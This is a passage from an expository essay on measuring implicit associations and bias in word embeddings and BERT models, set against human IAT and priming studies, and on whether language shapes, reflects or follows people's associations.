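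Li and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the concept from unlabelled text without further assumptions. In their model, rotating the learned vectors doesn't change how well they fit the text, so no single number in a vector has to correspond to the concept. This is a serious problem for interpreting individual entries, but less so for the WEAT. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, and the researcher supplies labels in the form of lists of pleasant and unpleasant words, whereas the proof covers only unlabelled text.

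The WEAT subtracts a word's average cosine with unpleasant words from its average cosine with pleasant words, which also removes some of the effect of topic. If the topic of gardening brings *rose* equally close to both lists, its effect cancels out. It doesn't cancel when one attribute list shares a topic with a target list. Suppose writers have no feelings about rifles, so evaluation contributes 0.10 to *rifle*'s average cosine with each attribute list. Violent words in the unpleasant list, such as *murder*, share a topic with *rifle*. This adds 0.12 to *rifle*'s average cosine with the unpleasant words but only 0.02 to its average with the pleasant ones. *Rifle* then scores 0.12 − 0.22 = −0.10, as if writers disliked rifles.

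As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose subtracting a baseline. A language model rewrites the text to remove the concept but keep the topic, and researchers subtract the rewritten version's score from the original score. For single words, a researcher could use a simpler method and replace the violent words with unpleasant words about food or weather. If weapons still score low, topic is an unlikely explanation.

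They also recommend checking whether a measure is stable, whether it separates cases that experts agree on, and whether it predicts anything that simpler measures don't. These checks can succeed for one set of vectors and fail for another. Fang and colleagues found convergent and discriminant evidence only in some cases, and vectors from models that process whole sentences generally represented survey questions better than GloVe vectors did. So a successful test of flowers and insects in GloVe is weak evidence that a test on immigration or old age is valid in the same vectors.

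### Association without relation

Even a valid measure of association may leave out things people know. Cats and mice are strongly associated, but a person who has both concepts also knows that cats eat mice. Ben is the boss in "Ben manages Julia", and Julia is the boss in "Julia manages Ben". Taken on their own, the two sentences still give GloVe the same co-occurrence counts, because they contain the same words at the same distances.

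Psychologists have a similar debate about attitudes. On the associative view, liking Peter is a link between *Peter* and good things, while on the propositional view it is something more like a statement, which specifies how they are related and can be true or false. Bao, in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)* (2024), applies the propositional view to text. "It's been a pleasure meeting Peter" and "Peter listens to music for pleasure" both contain *Peter* and *pleasure*, but only the first expresses something good about him. Word vectors also can't easily separate being happy from wanting to be happy, since *I* and *happy* occur together in sentences about both.

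The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT) uses BERT models, which learn by predicting words that the training program has hidden. The researcher writes a sentence with a gap, such as "I ___ rose", and gets the model's probabilities for *like* and *dislike*. The test then compares each word's probability across two sentences:

log probability ratio of a word = log p(word in sentence A) − log p(word in sentence B)

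Suppose a model gives *like* a probability of 0.020 and *dislike* 0.002 in the sentence about a rose, and 0.006 and 0.003 in the same sentence about a wasp. The natural logarithm of the rose-to-wasp probability ratio is 1.20 for *like* and −0.41 for *dislike*, a difference of 1.61. *Like* is more probable than *dislike* in both sentences, perhaps because it is a more common word. Comparing the two sentences removes that general effect and leaves how much more strongly the model associates *like*, relative to *dislike*, with the rose than with the wasp.

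Bao ran 15 studies with 12 BERT models and reports that the test reproduced well-known findings from the IAT and the WEAT. The attitude studies include a discriminant check. The models chose between *like* and *dislike*, and also between *notice* and *ignore*, which concern attention rather than liking. If roses score higher than wasps on the first pair but not on the second, the score reflects something more specific than a general link with positive-sounding words.

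The sentences used to measure the gender associations of 50 occupations included "The ___ works as a nurse", with *man* and *woman* as options. The scores correlated at 0.74 with the share of men in each job. Scores from a single model were unreliable, with an average agreement between models of 0.28, but the average over all 12 models had a reliability of 0.82.

Bao concludes that the findings support the propositional view of meaning in text. The occupation result gives this view little support, because ordinary word vectors correlated more strongly with employment, at 0.89. The two sets of scores also correlated with each other at 0.86. Combining these figures with the FMAT's own correlation with employment gives a correlation of about −0.11 between FMAT scores and employment after controlling for the word-vector scores, so the FMAT added no detectable information. The result shows that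 word association alone can answer a question about who works as a nurse, but not that sentences are worse than word lists, because the models were trained on different text.

The sentences in Bao's test express propositions, but the model may not use the relation in them. A BERT model could fill the gap before "works as a nurse" by choosing the gender most associated with *nurse*. A stricter test would keep the words the same and change only the relation. A model that uses the relation should name Ben as the boss after "Ben manages Julia" and Julia after "Julia manages Ben". Static vectors cannot pass this test, but language models that process whole sentences could. The objection that association is not enough for a concept therefore applies much more to the WEAT than to these models.

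Like the word-embedding test, the IAT may not capture how two things are related, because a key press doesn't reveal what relation the participant has in mind. For example, on the race IAT, thinking of a group as oppressed may speed up the same responses as disliking it. Bao notes that automatic responses can come from propositions as well as from associations that don't specify a relation, so speed doesn't show which of them the IAT measures. If both tests leave out the relation, their results can agree perfectly even when people and the model differ about it.

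### What causes the match?

Researchers can change the text used to train word vectors and measure the effect on their associations. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues developed a method to estimate how removing particular documents would change a GloVe embedding's WEAT score, then removed documents and retrained to check. The estimates were very accurate for both *New York Times* and Wikipedia text, so researchers can trace a score to the documents that raise or lower it.

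Tracing a score to its source documents shows that the text causes the score, but a document such as a factual report on poverty can raise a score without expressing a prejudice. Deleting text can also change scores just by changing word frequencies, as Valentini and colleagues found when they removed sentences containing *he*. So someone still has to read the documents to find out whether they express a prejudice.

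For people, the direction of cause is much less clear. In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, Hauser and Schwarz looked for evidence that word patterns shape people's associations. This is hard to test because feelings and word patterns go together for most words. People say they like flowers, respond to them as pleasant and write about them alongside pleasant words, so any of these could explain the others. Hauser and Schwarz therefore used neutral verbs that tend to appear near good or bad words, as Apsel and Jones later did with language models. *Cause*, for example, has an average rating of 5.1 on a scale from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant).

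Word2vec vectors placed four verbs with bad neighbours (*cause*, *commit*, *ease* and *peddle*) closer to the unpleasant words from the 1998 IAT, and four with good neighbours (*gain*, *guarantee*, *restore* and *provide*) closer to the pleasant ones. Another eight verbs had similar ratings but no such difference in their neighbours.

An IAT needs two opposed categories, which these verbs don't form, so the researchers used evaluative priming. Participants see a verb for a fifth of a second, then a noun or picture in its place, which they classify as positive or negative as fast as possible. If *cause* has a negative association, it should speed up responses to *greed* and slow down responses to *sunshine*. In the first experiment, 78 students classified nouns, and in the second, 89 classified pictures of things such as kittens and cockroaches.

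The table shows how many milliseconds slower responses were when the verb and the noun or picture didn't match. The figures are averages calculated from the published response times.

| Type of verb | Nouns | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, with good or bad neighbours | 21.0 | 41.5 |
| Neutral, without such neighbours | −12.5 | 2.5 |
| Strongly positive or negative | – | 45.5 |

Verbs that people call neutral therefore affected responses to pictures almost as much as openly positive and negative verbs did. None of the nouns in the first experiment commonly occurs near the verbs, and the second experiment used no nouns at all, so familiar pairs such as *cause* and *death* can't explain the results directly.

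The two groups of verbs differed in their ratings. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only four verbs in each group, even a large difference could fail to reach significance. The published test result implies a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. The comparison verbs are therefore important, because they had similar ratings but produced no such effect.

A bigger limitation is the small number of verbs. The statistical tests show that other students would probably respond to these verbs in the same way, but not that other verbs would have the same effect. In the first experiment, the comparison verbs had a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction, more than half the size of the main result, so the peculiarities of a few words can alone produce effects of this kind. The second experiment used the same verbs, so its agreement with the first doesn't remove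 the problem.

The priming task may also measure what people expect more than what they feel. A reader who sees *cause* expects something bad to follow, because in English it usually does. This expectation would speed up the response to a cockroach even if the reader felt nothing negative about causes. Word patterns would still have affected the reader, but through a prediction about the next word, which is close to what a language model learns.

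### Three explanations

One explanation of the match is that language shapes people's associations. The experiments with neutral verbs fit this well, but Hauser and Schwarz concede that the experiments didn't change anyone's experience of language, so the associations could have come first. Experiments that change people's experience give more direct support. In one that Hauser and Schwarz cite, people came to like neutral words better after the words had repeatedly appeared with positive ones, too briefly to notice. In a 2012 experiment that Lynott and colleagues describe, emotional news stories about foreign criminals temporarily strengthened the association between foreigners and crime. Unemotional stories had no such effect, which suggests that putting words together is not always enough to strengthen an association.

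A second possibility is that people shape language by choosing words that fit their attitudes. The newspaper study shows how hard it is to separate this from the first explanation. *Daily Mail* readers scored higher on the immigration IAT, and immigration words had more negative neighbours on their newspaper's website. The difference in scores was 0.31 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). It was larger among people who read their paper at least once a week, at 0.43 (p = 0.013), as one would expect if reading had an effect.

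But people choose their newspaper, and frequent readers may be the ones whose views fit it best. When asked directly, *Daily Mail* readers were much more likely to say that immigration was too high, a difference of 1.04 standard deviations and over three times the difference in IAT scores. That looks more like people choosing a paper they agree with than like word patterns influencing them without their noticing, although the IAT difference would also be smaller if the IAT were a noisier measure. Age accounts for roughly a fifth of the gap in IAT scores, because *Daily Mail* readers were about five years older on average and older people scored higher.

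The third explanation is that language and people's associations both reflect the world. Most nurses are women, so people meet female nurses and writers describe them, and the association would appear in minds and in texts even if neither influenced the other. This is the simplest explanation of the results for occupations, and probably of much of the dislike of wasps. It works less well for the verb *cause*, which English speakers use mostly for bad things even though good things have causes too.

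The explanations can all apply to the same association. A child meets mostly female nurses, reads stories in which nurses are women, and later writes *she* for a nurse whose gender nobody has mentioned. Hauser and Schwarz repeat an earlier review's suggestion for separating the explanations, which is to check whether a culture's language changes before its implicit associations do. Randomly assigning people to read different texts for several months would be more convincing, though harder to arrange.

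An experiment with invented words could test causes and concepts together. Researchers would write texts in which one new verb means "to bring about pain" and another means "to relieve pain", so that both have equally unpleasant neighbours. People would read the texts and take a priming test, and a model would train on the same texts. If people respond positively to the verb for relief while the model's vectors place both verbs near the unpleasant words, the people and the model have learned different things from the same sentences. Hauser and Schwarz's list already contains a verb of this kind, *ease*, which has unpleasant neighbours, presumably because people ease pain and tension, even though easing pain is good. They report only group averages, so we don't know whether the students responded to the word's neighbours or to its meaning.
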